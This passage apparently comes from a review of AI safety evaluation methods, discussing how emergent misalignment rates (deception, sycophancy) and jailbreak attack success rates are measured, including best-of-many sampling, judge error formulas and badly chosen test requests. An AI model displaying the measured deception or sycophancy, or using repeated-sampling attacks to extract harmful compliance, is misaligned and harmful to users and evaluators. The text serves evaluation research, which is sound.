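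A single rate can also hide differences that matter to a decision. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models, where both models in a pair had the same rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions. In the median pair, the behaviour that differed most differed by 0.28 on their normalised scale, about four times what resampling the questions would produce. A developer choosing a model for a job where deception is the main risk therefore needs the separate results.

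*We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* concludes, from a manual reading of answers, that the usual method overstates the rate of emergent misalignment because it counts some types of response below the cut-off that aren't "emergent". Moving the cut-off wouldn't correct this overstatement.

### Attack success rates

Safety researchers also test how often attackers can get a model to comply with harmful requests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that these attack success rates often can't support comparisons between systems or attacks. For a sound comparison, they require the rates to estimate comparable quantities and to do so accurately.

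Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a comparison in which Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack and 31% for a rival. Huang's attack sampled 392 responses to each request and kept the most promising one, while the rival got a single response. If each try has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 tries succeeds 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each and succeeded on 83% of them. Another study reported a rate of 88% for the best of 17 specialised attacks, although it used a different judge.

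Using the same number of tries for both systems makes the comparison fairer, but that number can still decide the verdict. Suppose system X complies on 10% of tries for every request, while system Y always complies with 20% of requests and never with the rest. With one try per request, the success rates are 10% for X and 20% for Y. With 50 tries, they are 99.5% and 20%. The chance of at least one success in K tries is

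1 − (1 − p)ᴷ,

where p is the chance on each try. This is a monotone transformation of p, so it can't change which system is safer on a single request, but it can reverse the average over requests when neither system's distribution of p dominates the other's. The right K depends on how many tries a real attacker would have.

Errors by the judge can also make equally safe systems look different. If a system truly complies with a share α of requests, its expected measured rate is

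tα + f(1 − α),

where t is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and f is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, two systems each comply half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. Those figures imply that t and f are 0.76 and 0.16 for the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second. An evaluator who knew these error rates could recover the true share as (measured rate − f)/(t − f), which is 50% for both. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and attack.

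This correction doesn't help if the requests are poorly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged that complying would clearly break the rules for one request, would be borderline for seven and would be clearly acceptable for two, so a high success rate on those requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.
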